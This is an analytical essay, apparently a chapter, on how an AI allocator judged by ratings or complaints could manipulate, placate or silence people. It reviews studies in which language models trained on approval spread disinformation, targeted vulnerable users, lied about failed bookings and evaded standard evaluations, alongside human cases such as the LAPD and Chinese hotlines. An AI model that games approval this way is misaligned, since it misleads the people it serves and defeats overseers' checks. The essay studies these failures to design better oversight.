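In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether competing for approval makes a language model less truthful. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell products, win elections and attract likes on social media. In the election task, a model read the biography of a congressional candidate and wrote two versions of a short campaign speech. Twenty simulated voters, all played by another AI, GPT-4o-mini, read both versions, wrote down their thoughts and chose one.

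El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they kept whichever of two speeches most voters preferred and trained the model to produce more text like it, including the reasoning the model had written before the speech. In text feedback, they also trained the model to predict each voter's thoughts, so that it could learn why a speech had worked. They trained on 1,024 biographies and tested on another 1,024.

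The paper's abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, but these numbers come from different models. Llama trained with text feedback won 54.9% of votes against its untrained version, 4.9 points above an even split, and its disinformation rose by 26.2%. Qwen trained with rejection fine-tuning produced 22.3% more disinformation but gained only 2.4 points.

| Model and training | Vote share against untrained model | Speeches with disinformation, before | After |
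|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |

The instructions told the models to stay faithful to the biography while making the speech as compelling as possible. Training on votes made the models less faithful to the biography, but the increase in disinformation is only about one or two speeches in a hundred. An AI judge counted a speech as disinformation only if it contained a number missing from the biography, such as an invented "twenty years of service", so a false promise without a number would not be counted.

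The simulated audience is a bigger weakness. El and Zou based their voters on a collection of character sketches that includes Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When they repeated the experiment with voters described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, the models still gained votes, but the amount of disinformation did not change on average. Populist language, such as "fight for the people", increased with both audiences, so that finding is more robust, though such language is closer to framing than to lying.

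El and Zou also tested one model on real people, but only in the sales task. The 38 participants preferred the trained model's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, close to the gain in simulation. Nobody checked the election results with real people. El and Zou acknowledge that real voters can look things up and punish a candidate who makes false claims. The simulated voters saw only two paragraphs, and the outcome did not affect them.

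Koster and colleagues' AI could win votes only by handing out money, while El and Zou's models had only words, and some of them invented facts more often after training. An allocator could use both money and words, and neither experiment shows how it would divide its effort between them.

### Finding the people who are easiest to move

An older experiment demonstrates tailoring most clearly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about urges such as taking drugs. The researchers made some users easy to exploit by having them reward the chatbot for encouraging these urges. The other users rewarded sensible advice.

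Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to recognise them from hints about their character. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice. This strategy earns the most reward, because a model that treated all users alike would lose reward from one group or the other.

It also makes the behaviour hard to find. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. When 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Mixing in safety training improved some test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. An auditor who reads a random sample of letters has the same problem, since 98 out of 100 will be fine.

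In another of their settings, blocking one kind of persuasion led to another. A booking assistant tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. It learned in training to claim that the booking had succeeded, because this earned a good rating at the time. The researchers then used a second AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lies stopped, but the model started talking users out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

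Williams and colleagues simulated the users in this study and wrote them to reward bad behaviour. They argue that a small minority of real people behaving this way would be enough to cause the same problem, and their 2% result supports this. They didn't measure how large that minority is.

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for targeting in 15 models, a wider range than earlier work. Each model acted as a company chat assistant advising customers on a choice between two options, first with no sales goal, to find which option it recommended by default, and then with instructions to promote the other one. One airline customer asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher and mentioned that money was very tight. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund 20 times out of 20. When told to promote the voucher, it used her lack of money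 as a reason to take it.

To separate targeting from ordinary salesmanship, Jiang and colleagues paired each message with a control that stated the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." Across nine open models, having a sales goal led the models to use the customer's situation as leverage more often. This increase was 10.4 percentage points larger when money was tight than when it wasn't, and 6.7 points larger when the customer was anxious than when they weren't. Twelve of the 15 models targeted money worries or distress. One of the newest, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the company's option in at most 2.1% of its replies, so this behaviour is avoidable.

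Here the goal came from an instruction, whereas Williams and colleagues' models learned theirs in training. The two studies suggest that an allocator could learn from ratings to target people, and that many current models will readily do so once they have a goal that it serves. Neither study measured whether customers were swayed. Tailoring may also add less than is often assumed, since Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which personalised political messages did little better than generic ones.

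The paired design is useful to a city because it needs no access to the allocator's workings. An inspector can send in two reports of damp that are identical except that one tenant says he is anxious and the other says he is calm, then compare the replies. Software can help to read them. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors to judge whether a sales push exploited the customer's situation. The best detectors classified 83% of pushes correctly, while general-purpose AI judges managed at most 62%. Detectors were less accurate on kinds of vulnerability that were missing from their training.

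### When real users approve

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a live product that moved in this direction. On 25 April 2025 the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

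The update added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It didn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

The failed checks are more relevant to an allocator than the failed training. Before releasing the new model, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The people who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the company's formal tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI followed the users' ratings despite the testers' unease. A city in the same position would have to choose between a rising satisfaction score and the unease of a few housing inspectors.

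In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when user metrics look good.

Anthropic, another AI developer, has since published larger-scale evidence about ratings. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations with its assistant, Claude. They looked for conversations that could give users a distorted picture of reality, replace their moral judgements with the assistant's, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, distortion of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

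But in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. In some conversations, the assistant confirmed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word. Some of those users later regretted it and said the messages hadn't sounded like them.

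Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for harm because they usually couldn't see what users did next. People who click a rating button may also differ from people who don't. The result still shows that a rating given at the end of a conversation can be highest where the conversation served the person badly, though not that the assistant was aiming for approval. A system that learned from those ratings alone would learn to have more conversations that serve people badly. Jiang and colleagues summarise a smaller result that supports this, from an experiment by Sabour and colleagues. AI advisers with a hidden objective made the odds of people choosing the worse option five to eight times as high, yet the participants still rated the advisers as helpful.

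### True information changes answers too

Accurate information can change people's answers, so a city can't deal with persuasion by treating every change as suspect. Telling tenants that their new roof is finished should raise their ratings. If the allocator finds asbestos and tells the tenants, their ratings will probably fall, but they will be better informed. A ban on messages would block both pieces of news.

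The city should check what the allocator leaves out, as well as whether each message is accurate. Suppose the allocator drafts a hundred true statements every month and sends tenants the ten that raise its ratings most. Tenants would hear about the new roof but never about the asbestos, and they would have a false picture of their building even though every statement they received was true. In particular, the city should check whether the allocator ever reports, without being asked, news that lowers its ratings.

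The size of the effect also doesn't show whether people were informed or manipulated. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an AI that persuades by supplying a lot of information could leave people better informed, if the information is accurate. In their experiments, accuracy varied widely between models. An allocator that moves ratings by five points may have done so entirely by telling people the truth.

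### A working test

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews definitions of manipulation by AI and finds that they draw on four ideas: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A causal diagram can reveal the incentives. The city can turn the other three into a practical test of individual messages by also asking whether people would endorse the influence once they knew about it.

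Carroll and colleagues define intent in a way that doesn't require a mind. A system intends a behaviour if people can understand the system as planning or reasoning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They add that researchers haven't agreed on how to establish this. A city can look for a practical sign of intent by changing the survey date and telling the allocator. If the allocator moves its reassuring letters to match the new date, it is sending them for the sake of the score.

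Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. An evaluator can test for it by asking tenants what they think a letter was for and comparing their answers with how the allocator chose it. This is better than asking whether the letter manipulated them, because that question encourages them to say yes.

A message harms people when it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. Comparing them with how they were before the message would be a mistake, because people change anyway and many changes are good. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a news service that updates its readers' beliefs.

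To measure endorsement, the city explains to a sample of recipients how the allocator selected the message and what the message left out. It then asks whether they are glad they received it and whether they want to change their rating.

It isn't always wrong to choose a message for its effect on the score. A good landlord who replaces a roof also wants the tenants to know about it. A reasonable rule is to call a message manipulation if the allocator chose it for the score and it is also covert, harmful, or something the people it influences wouldn't endorse.

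| Message | Chosen for the score? | Purpose hidden? | Tenants worse off? | Endorsed once explained? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the roof is finished | Perhaps | No | No | Yes | Information |
| Letter blaming damp on laundry, sent before a survey | Yes | Yes | Yes, they stop asking for a roof | Probably not | Manipulation |
| Open three-year campaign in favour of cooler homes | Yes | No | They say not | Yes | Information |

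The test works badly on the campaign. Suppose the allocator announces that it wants tenants to live with less heating, explains that this will save money and improve its ratings, and sends them well-written articles every month. After three years, most of them regard 16 degrees as comfortable and are proud of it. Nothing was hidden, they report no harm, and they endorse the campaign when the city explains it. But their endorsement may be the main thing the campaign produced. By the standards they held three years earlier, their flats are cold, and the allocator has persuaded them not to mind.

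They may also have changed their minds for good reasons, and the test doesn't show which happened. Whoever designs the channel has to decide whether an allocator should be free to change what people want. The city can improve the test somewhat by asking people the campaign hasn't reached, such as new tenants, whether they would agree to three years of it.

The rule also raises false alarms. Carroll and colleagues mention organ donation, where changing the default on the form greatly increases registrations because most people leave the default alone. This influence is intended and many people never notice it, so the rule would classify it as manipulation, although plenty of people would consider it a good policy. A false alarm like this only requires the city to do a review, so a designer should probably accept some.

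### What people can check for themselves

Someone might object that persuasion matters little when people are asked about their daily lives, since no letter will convince a tenant that her cold radiator is hot.

This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among people who knew more. That difference is modest, and it concerns knowledge of a policy, not personal experience. No experiment described here tried to change how people rate a service they use every day. The GPT-4o episode offers some support, since within two days of the full release OpenAI could see from early use, including users' feedback, that something was wrong.

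The objection is probably right about plain facts such as a cold radiator, but surveys rarely ask only for facts. A tenant's answer to "How satisfied are you with your heating?" also depends on what she thinks is normal, whether she blames the landlord or the weather, and whether she believes anyone could do better. She can't check most of these beliefs from home, and an allocator can influence all of them without denying that the flat is cold. The city can reduce the problem by asking how many days the heating failed last week.

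People also have to experience a result before they rate it if their ratings are to reflect that experience. The customer of Williams and colleagues' booking assistant would have discovered the truth at the airport, after he had already given a thumbs-up. The delay is a few hours for heating and most of a working life for a pension. A worker who joins a pension scheme at 30 and retires at 65 could rate it every quarter, 140 times, before drawing any money from it, and each rating would reflect what people had told her about the scheme.

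Many of an economic allocator's decisions are like a pension, in that the public may not learn for decades whether they were good. These include how much to invest, how large a reserve of medicines to keep and when to replace a water main. Lived experience could even make this worse. If the allocator can't persuade people that a cold flat is warm but can persuade them to trust a weak pension fund, it will get the best ratings by paying for heating out of pension contributions. Tenants would then be warm, and their high ratings would be sincere. The city would have to ask an actuary who doesn't depend on the allocator whether the pension is sound.

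## Recognising placation

An allocator that can't persuade a tenant that her cold flat is warm may still be able to stop her complaining. It can pay her a little, patch the problem until the quarter ends, or send the repair crew to her and leave her quieter neighbours waiting. Such placation lowers the complaint count just as a proper repair would.

### Who complains and who stays quiet

Suppose a new roof for the damp block of 300 flats costs £600,000, and 60 households complain. If the allocator gives each of them £200 to close the complaint, it spends £12,000 and the number of complaints drops to zero. It could repeat these payments every quarter for twelve years and still spend less than the roof costs. The other 240 households get nothing, and since they never complained, they don't affect the count.

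Giving tenants rent credits instead of a new roof works only while few of them ask. If all 300 households claim the credit, the payments exceed the price of the roof in two and a half years. So an allocator that placates people gains by settling complaints privately and one at a time. Compensation isn't wrong in itself, and a tenant waiting for a new roof probably deserves a rent credit, but the credit becomes placation when the tenant gets it instead of the roof.

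Complaints also miss mistakes in people's favour. Suppose two people want a ground-floor flat, a wheelchair user and a man who dislikes stairs and writes a lot of letters. If the allocator gives the next vacant one to the letter writer, he won't complain that he got it by mistake, and the wheelchair user may never learn that it was available.

Canice Prendergast's *Consumers and Agency Problems* (2002) argues that consumer feedback improves officials' decisions when consumers want the same thing as the officials' employer, but can make people worse off overall when they want something different, as with many public benefits. His *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (2003) adds that officials who fear complaints have a reason to give people what they ask for even when they shouldn't. An agency may therefore do best to ignore some legitimate complaints.

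### A model of oversight by complaint

In *Drive and Wave*, Prendergast (2021) applies the idea to the police. In his model, an officer decides whether to pursue a suspect and, if so, whether to use excessive force, which makes an arrest more likely. The suspect can complain about force, and the victim of the crime can complain that the officer did nothing. Pursuit is risky even for a careful officer, because an encounter can escalate or an investigator can misjudge it.

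In simplified notation, the officer compares three payoffs:

stay away = −V

pursue properly = a − c − (1 − q)S

pursue with force = a + b − c − qS

Here, *a* is the officer's gain from the extra arrests that pursuit brings, *b* is his further gain from using force, and *c* is the effort of pursuing anyone. *S* is the penalty he can expect when a suspect has a case against him, allowing for the chance that nobody investigates or believes it. *V* is the corresponding penalty when a victim he ignored has a case against him. *q* is the chance that an encounter goes as he intended.

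With invented values of a = 5, b = 2, c = 2 and q = 0.8, the officer's choices are as follows:

| S | V | Stay away | Pursue properly | Pursue with force | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | Pursue with force |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Pursue properly |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −11 | Stay away |
| 20 | 2 | −2 | −1 | −11 | Pursue properly |

A moderate penalty for force improves the officer's conduct, but a large one makes him avoid the job unless victims can also penalise him for doing nothing. If the effort of pursuit makes it barely worthwhile for him, no penalty for force will produce proper policing by itself.

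In this model, complaints are misleading only when the people best placed to complain benefit from the official doing nothing, and the people whom inaction harms cannot notice or prove it. Prendergast contrasts this with online shopping. When a customer doesn't complain to Amazon, her parcel has arrived, whereas a suspect may have no complaint to make to a police department because the officer never approached him.

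A housing allocator can easily meet both conditions. Tenants who have to live behind scaffolding can photograph it and complain on the day it goes up. If nobody replaces the roof, other tenants, or even the same ones, will have damp walls in three years, but they have nothing to photograph yet.

### The Los Angeles police after 1998

Prendergast tested the model on the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD), which tightened its treatment of complaints and then loosened it. It tightened this treatment after a scandal in its Rampart division, where members of an anti-gang squad had committed serious crimes. From 1998, every complaint from the public went to the Internal Affairs Division. Recorded complaints rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 6,965 in 1998. The department had been removing about 13 officers a year, and in 1998 it dismissed 60.

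An officer couldn't get a promotion or a transfer while a complaint was open, even if it was groundless, and investigations in 1999 took almost nine months on average. In a survey that year, 80% of officers said they feared punishment for an honest mistake.

Many officers responded with what they called "drive and wave", cruising past in the patrol car instead of stopping. The ratio of arrests to recorded crimes fell 40% between 1998 and 2002, and 29% for the more serious category of crimes. Narcotics arrests, which often depend on an officer choosing to stop somebody, fell by about 45%.

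In November 2002, the department let commanders dismiss complaints they considered frivolous. By 2006, the overall arrest-to-crime rate had returned to its 1998 level, but the rate for serious crimes had recovered only about half of its decline.

Crime, public trust or record-keeping might have changed at the same time, so Prendergast made several comparisons to rule these out. The Los Angeles Sheriff's Department polices neighbouring areas with a similar population, and its rules didn't change. Its overall arrest-to-crime rate varied by no more than 4% after 1998. The rate also barely moved at the nine stations that are surrounded by LAPD territory. Other agencies that made arrests inside LAPD territory, such as the California Highway Patrol, had no similar dip. Officers could have distorted the ratio by recording fewer crimes, but arrests also fell relative to telephone calls and to the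 number of patrol units sent out.

The loosening in 2002 is the most convincing evidence. The department changed its rules because of a backlog of complaints, and it didn't publicise the change. Public anger or a sudden willingness to help the police is therefore unlikely to explain a recovery that began just then.

The size of the effect is less certain. When Prendergast compared the two forces station by station, the average fall for serious crimes between 1999 and 2002 was about 26% if each type of crime at each station counted equally, and 12% if common crimes counted for more. He has arrest data for only two years before officers began to respond. He also can't say whether they withdrew individually or by agreement, and a designer would learn less about incentives from an organised protest than from thousands of separate decisions.

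Fewer arrests may also have been partly a good thing. Some of the earlier arrests probably depended on excessive force, and in the model an officer who gives up force makes fewer arrests but does a better job. After 2002, use of force per serious crime rose by more than a third, and street stops grew from about 587,000 a year to 874,000. The department upheld none of the 800 complaints of racial profiling it received from 2007 to 2009. So the recovery in arrests came with much weaker protection for the people officers stopped.

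The homicide figures are some evidence that the withdrawal did harm. Between 1998 and 2002, homicides rose 49% in LAPD territory and stayed flat in the Sheriff's areas. Those in LAPD territory then fell again. Prendergast believes the reform contributed to the rise, but warns that the two areas were already on different trends. He draws no conclusion about crime as a whole.

A scoring rule that deducts points for complaints gives an allocator much the same incentive as these officers had, even though it has no career to protect. It might also react faster. Arrests did not fall sharply until 2000, probably because officers had to see slow investigations damage their colleagues' careers before they changed their habits. An allocator that knows its scoring rule could change its plans on the day the rule changes.

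The total number of complaints would have been a poor warning in Los Angeles, since the public made 9,244 in 2000, when officers were already withdrawing. Complaints from victims would have been little better. Most serious crimes never lead to an arrest, so a victim can't easily tell whether the officer tried. In early 2005, only 9 of the 71 complaints of neglect that the department upheld concerned a failure to investigate properly. As a remedy, Prendergast suggests checking a random sample of unsolved cases, which doesn't depend on anyone complaining.

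### Beijing's hotline

Beijing judges its officials by complaints on a far larger scale. Residents call 12345, the number for non-emergency government services, about anything from heating to noise. The hotline used to work badly, according to *From Buck-Passing to Rapid Response* (Li, Zeng and Liu, 2026). In 2017, a woman called repeatedly for two weeks about a blocked storm drain, while two offices each insisted that clearing it was the other's job. Somebody cleared the drain only after her story spread on social media.

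In 2019, the city began a reform called Swift Response to Public Complaints. It scores officials on how quickly they respond, what share of complaints they resolve and how satisfied the callers are. Every month the city ranks the offices, with an "honour list" for the best and a "shame roll" for the worst, and the scores count in officials' evaluations. One bureau chief told Li and colleagues that a place on the shame roll was a "political failure". Most complaints have a seven-day deadline.

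The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' *Putting People First for a Better Life Together* (2022) reports that Beijing's 12345 hotline initially had a resolution rate of 53% and a satisfaction rate of 65%. The Beijing Municipal Government's *'Annual Report' of Beijing's 12345 Citizen Service Hotline Released* (2025) reports a resolution rate of 96.7% and a satisfaction rate of 97% for 2024, when the hotline handled 24.2 million petitions and complaints.

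Some of this improvement is surely real. Li and colleagues report that the average time to resolve a complaint fell from more than 20 days to fewer than 5. Officials jointly resolved 78% of complaints involving several agencies in 2022, up from 42% in 2017. All the agencies involved now lose points if one of them stalls, and the researchers watched a street-office director use this rule to shame a bureau chief into cooperating. Officials also began to look for problems before anyone called. One district inspected air-conditioner drains in June so that fewer people would have reason to complain in July.

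The city's own figures are another encouraging sign, though a weak one. Complaints about heating, water, power and schools fell in 2024, while total use of the hotline rose by 12.9%. If people had given up on the hotline, total use would probably have fallen too. But part of the growth came from customers across the country complaining about travel and ticketing companies registered in Beijing, so total use could have risen even if residents with cold flats had stopped calling.

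Nearly all of this evidence comes from the government or people close to it. Li and colleagues had long-term insider access and could sit in on meetings closed to outsiders, but their 42 listed interviewees were all officials, community workers or hotline staff. They expect the seven-day deadline to encourage quick fixes that close a case without dealing with its cause, but they don't measure how often this happens. They give a resolution rate of 97% for the end of 2022, while the Academy's report from that December gives 94%. Either the two sources count differently, or the rate has hardly changed since.

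### Replies that close a case

*Mechanical Responsiveness* (Hu, Gong and Zhao, 2025) examines 861 petitions that citizens submitted online in one district of another large Chinese city, unnamed in the paper. Officials there must answer quickly, and their superiors discipline them if they miss the deadline. The researchers sorted the cases by what the government actually did, which the headline rates leave out.

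| What the government did | Share of cases | Public satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Replied and solved the problem | 31.2% | 92.1% |
| Replied and took some action, but didn't necessarily solve it | 37.8% | 62.3% |
| Only replied | 31.0% | 31.3% |

The district's annual completion rate was 91%. An official explained that completion usually means telling petitioners the outcome, whereas resolution means meeting their demands. Residents who asked the government to dismantle chemical plants that gave off toxic gas received a reply about a suspended housing project for villagers.

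Even the 31% figure overstates how often the district solved people's problems, because many of the solved cases were questions, such as how to get health insurance for a newborn. Officials fully dealt with 86% of the questions by answering them. Excluding questions, they solved only about 23% of cases. The district also chose which petitions to publish and left out sensitive ones, such as disputes over relocation, so the true figure may be even lower.

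Hu and colleagues describe "mechanical responsiveness", in which local officials use digital systems to look responsive to the superiors who can punish them, and satisfying citizens matters less. The petition office usually can't make another department fix anything, but it can always send a reply. An allocator would control the repair budget and could order the repair itself, but it would have the same incentive to just send a reply if that earned as many points as a repair.

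One case in the study closely resembles drive and wave. A construction company owed wages to more than 130 migrant workers, and officials helped arrange an agreement to pay them within ten days. One worker demanded his money within five days, insulted a new employee at the petition office and complained about her attitude, and her superiors reprimanded her. She told the researchers she had learned that officials should be "cold and neutral" towards petitioners.

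The public's ratings in this district were about three times as high for solved problems as for bare replies, which suggests that people can tell the difference when they are free to say so. Average satisfaction across all the rated cases was about 58%, far below Beijing's 97%. Beijing may solve many more problems, or its callers may be answering a different question. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the district let any citizen rate a case and fewer than half the cases received a rating.

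### AI in the complaint office

AI already does some of the work in these hotlines. In Beijing, it picks out the main points of a complaint and sends it to the responsible offices, naming one as the lead. Li and colleagues argue that this removed the old excuse that a problem was someone else's job.

Soon Kueh's *Why Deepseek Appeasing Karens is Key to CCP Stability* reports that other cities have added models from the Chinese company DeepSeek since early 2025. Kunshan says it now processes complaints in 30% less time. The technology chief of Liaoning's hotline says that sending a complaint to the right department now takes seconds instead of ten minutes. But a university survey of 36 major cities found that only 14 offered AI services on their hotline websites. Few of those systems could file a complaint, and the researchers found them poor at solving problems.

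These figures measure how quickly paperwork is processed, but not whether anyone fixed the problem. People still decide what to repair, so the hotlines aren't evidence of how an AI would behave if its score depended on complaints. But they do show how an AI allocator might come to receive complaints, choose remedies and close cases without any official being involved.

AI could also make it very easy to soothe people. In Sixth Tone's *When China's Fix-Everything Hotline Breaks Down*, a researcher who studied hotlines in two northern Chinese cities between 2015 and 2017 describes how human operators did this. They couldn't solve callers' problems themselves, but they had to listen patiently, and their training was essentially to "let callers hear you smile". One city's contractor had to answer at least 96% of calls. An AI could meet that target at any hour and never lose its temper, and callers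 might sincerely report that it had treated them well.

### What the published rates leave open

A city could publish a resolution rate of 97% because crews repair nearly everything people report, or because officials close cases with a reply, a payment or a coat of paint. To tell which, readers need a definition of "resolved" and someone independent to check that the cases meet it.

Callers' satisfaction doesn't show that their complaints were resolved, because they may be rating the operator's manners. If Beijing's starting satisfaction and resolution rates covered the same callers, at least 12 in every 100 were satisfied although nobody had resolved their complaint.

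Neither rate includes people who never called. Officials could get perfect scores by serving callers well and taking the money from districts where few people call. The rates also don't show how many complaints are about problems officials had already marked as resolved. And some people may stay silent out of fear, a concern in a country where local officials have intercepted petitioners on their way to the capital.

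None of this shows that Beijing's figures are false. A city that had truly resolved 97% of complaints would publish the same number, and it could easily strengthen its case by publishing what happened to a random sample of closed complaints.

### Votes reward the rescue

Voters can also reward placation. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared US election results with government spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster but not for preparedness spending beforehand, even though the study estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about 15 dollars of later damage.

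*How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?* (Bechtel and Hainmueller, 2011) found that German voters also rewarded relief. After the government helped areas that flooded in 2002, its main party gained about 7 percentage points there in that year's election. About a quarter of the gain lasted until the next election in 2005. The study didn't test whether voters would have rewarded better flood defences.

Disaster relief is a real service to people who have lost their homes, but it becomes placation when a government lets preventable disasters happen because relief is more popular than prevention. This can work even when voters are sensible, because they see the blankets arrive but have little way of knowing whether a new flood wall prevented a flood or was unnecessary.

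An allocator that depends on votes would face the same choice with an old water main. Replacing it means months of roadworks and no visible benefit. If the allocator waits for it to burst, it can deliver bottled water within the hour and pay generous compensation. It could also plan for the burst far more precisely than a politician could, and store the water in a nearby warehouse beforehand.

### Telling placation from service

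Repeat complaints are the easiest sign to check. The city should link them by address and fault, because an old problem looks new under a new ticket number. Suppose the allocator paints over damp in 100 flats in January and closes all 100 complaints. If 70 of those flats report damp again the following winter, it solved the problem in 30 at most. The city has to allow time for the fault to return, which for damp is a full year. Some leaks are hard to find, so a repeat complaint can also follow an honest repair. The city should therefore compare the allocator's repeat rate with that of a landlord who does similar repairs and whose score doesn't depend on complaints. People who have given up won't complain twice, so an inspector should also visit some of the flats that didn't report the fault again.

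Unequal treatment of equal need is stronger evidence of placation. A complaint is a good reason to inspect a flat, but if the inspector finds two flats equally damp, the one whose tenant complained shouldn't get a new wall while the other gets nothing, unless there is a legitimate reason, such as the complaint mentioning a child with asthma. Similarly, if compensation rises with the number of letters a tenant writes and not with the damage to her home, the allocator is paying her to stop complaining.

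Appeals to an authority above the allocator are another warning sign. In the district that Hu and colleagues studied, more citizens petitioned higher levels of government even as the response rate rose. A few of them may have had unreasonable demands, but a growing number suggests that cases are being closed with replies that don't satisfy the people who complained.

Avoided work leaves no complaint to trace, so the city has to compare the work the allocator does with the work that is needed. Prendergast used arrests per crime, and a landlord could use roof repairs per leaking roof, with the leaks counted independently. If jobs that need scaffolding become rare while the number of leaks stays the same, the allocator is probably avoiding those jobs. It may have run out of money, but then quieter jobs of similar cost should have become rare too.

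Finally, the city can require separate counts of cases that ended in a lasting repair, a temporary fix, a payment or only a reply. The allocator will then have a reason to label a coat of paint as a lasting repair, or to file a second complaint about the same wall as a new kind of fault.

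## Recognising suppression and redesign of the channel

An allocator that files a repeat complaint as a new kind of fault improves its count without helping the tenant. If it also controls how people complain and how the city counts them, it can do this on a much larger scale by suppressing complaints or redesigning the channel. A new form or category affects all 40,000 households at once, while a persuasive letter or a rent credit has to work on each tenant individually.

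### How silence comes to count as success

The simplest way to suppress complaints is to make them harder to file. Suppose 1,000 tenants have a fault to report, and at each page of the form, one in five of those still filling it in gives up. A one-page form produces 800 complaints. A six-page form produces about 260, even though the allocator hasn't repaired anything.

Delay has a similar effect. A tenant whose boiler breaks in January and who hears nothing until April has probably bought a heater by then, and may not bother to reply. If the rules close a case as resolved when the tenant doesn't answer within seven days, the allocator can get a complaint recorded as a success by delaying its response.

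Fear is the easiest way to suppress complaints, because people learn from what happens to their neighbours. If the allocator inspects the tenancy of everyone who complains, and one man loses his flat over an unregistered lodger, the rest of the block will hear about it. The people who depend most on the allocator have the most to lose, so they are likely to stop complaining first. Where one system supplies housing, food and medicine, nearly everyone could be that dependent.

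Some friction is useful, because a repair crew needs to know the address and when someone will be at home. The city can therefore check, for each page of the form, whether any repair decision uses the answers. If nobody reads page four, it only makes people give up. The city can also compare complaints with an independent count of faults. If inspectors find damp in 300 flats every winter, and complaints from those flats fall from 150 to 60, tenants have either got used to the damp or given up reporting it.

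### How Chinese officials stopped petitioners

Chinese citizens can take grievances to "letters and visits" offices, which exist at every level of government. People whose local officials won't help often travel to the provincial capital or Beijing to petition there. Carl Minzner, a scholar of Chinese law, explained in testimony published in the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *China's Citizen Complaint System* (2010) that local officials' superiors set them targets for social order, often expressed as numbers of petitions. In Anhui province, officials received a warning if a group of 50 or more took a petition to the provincial capital, or if 20 or more went to Beijing. The thresholds for suspension were 100 and 30.

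Officials could meet these targets by settling disputes or by stopping people from petitioning about them. Minzner said that officials used thugs and kidnapping to keep petitioners from reaching higher levels of government. Human Rights Watch found that local officials often sent plain-clothes "retrievers" to Beijing to attack and intimidate petitioners, and it knew of no successful prosecutions for such abuse. Some local authorities also bribed staff at the national petition office to delete registrations, which lowered the count even after petitioners had reached the office.

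The thresholds affected petitioners too. Minzner cites a study that found officials addressed fewer than 0.2% of individual petitions. But when 70 migrant workers surrounded a Party headquarters in Anhui in 2006 over unpaid wages, provincial leaders arranged compensation the next day, even though the province's high court had ruled against the workers. Under a scoring rule that starts at 20 people, officials have little reason to help one person, and petitioners learn to come in large groups.

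The central government began ranking regions by their petitioners in 2005, according to Caixin's *Papering over the Cracks* (2013). The South China Morning Post's *Controversial list of 'illegal' petitioners is halted* reports that the national petition office stopped compiling the monthly ranking after new leaders took office in March 2013, because people blamed the ranking for abuse and illegal detention.

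Within about two months, Hefei, the capital of Anhui, had announced a ranking of its own. Each month, leaders of the two districts or counties with the most petitioners would be called in for "tea", a euphemism for a disciplinary meeting. After three months at the top, they could lose their posts. In a column on the change, translated by the human rights organisation Dui Hua, Yao Wenhui of the *Kunming Evening News* argued that officials would intercept petitioners even without rankings, because most petitions concern conflicts with those officials and expose what they have done.

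It is hard to tell whether ending the national ranking helped. Mai, citing state media, reports that the number of petitions fell by a quarter between 2013 and 2016. But the government also steered disputes into the courts and cracked down on rights lawyers over the same period, and the petition office didn't release the numbers. The fall could reflect fewer grievances, more lawsuits or more fear.

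An allocator is unlikely to hire thugs, and it has no reason to hide past misconduct unless exposure would lower its score. Removing complaints from that score should therefore reduce its motive to suppress them more than the 2013 change reduced Chinese officials' motive. But Hefei's ranking illustrates a risk for any allocator that delegates work. If the city stops counting complaints against the allocator, but the allocator still counts them against its contractors, the contractors have the same reason as before to keep tenants quiet.

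### Chatbots that keep people from reaching a human

Companies already use AI to handle customer complaints. They commonly judge a chatbot by its deflection rate, the share of conversations that end without involving a human employee. A customer who gives up raises this rate as much as one who gets an answer.

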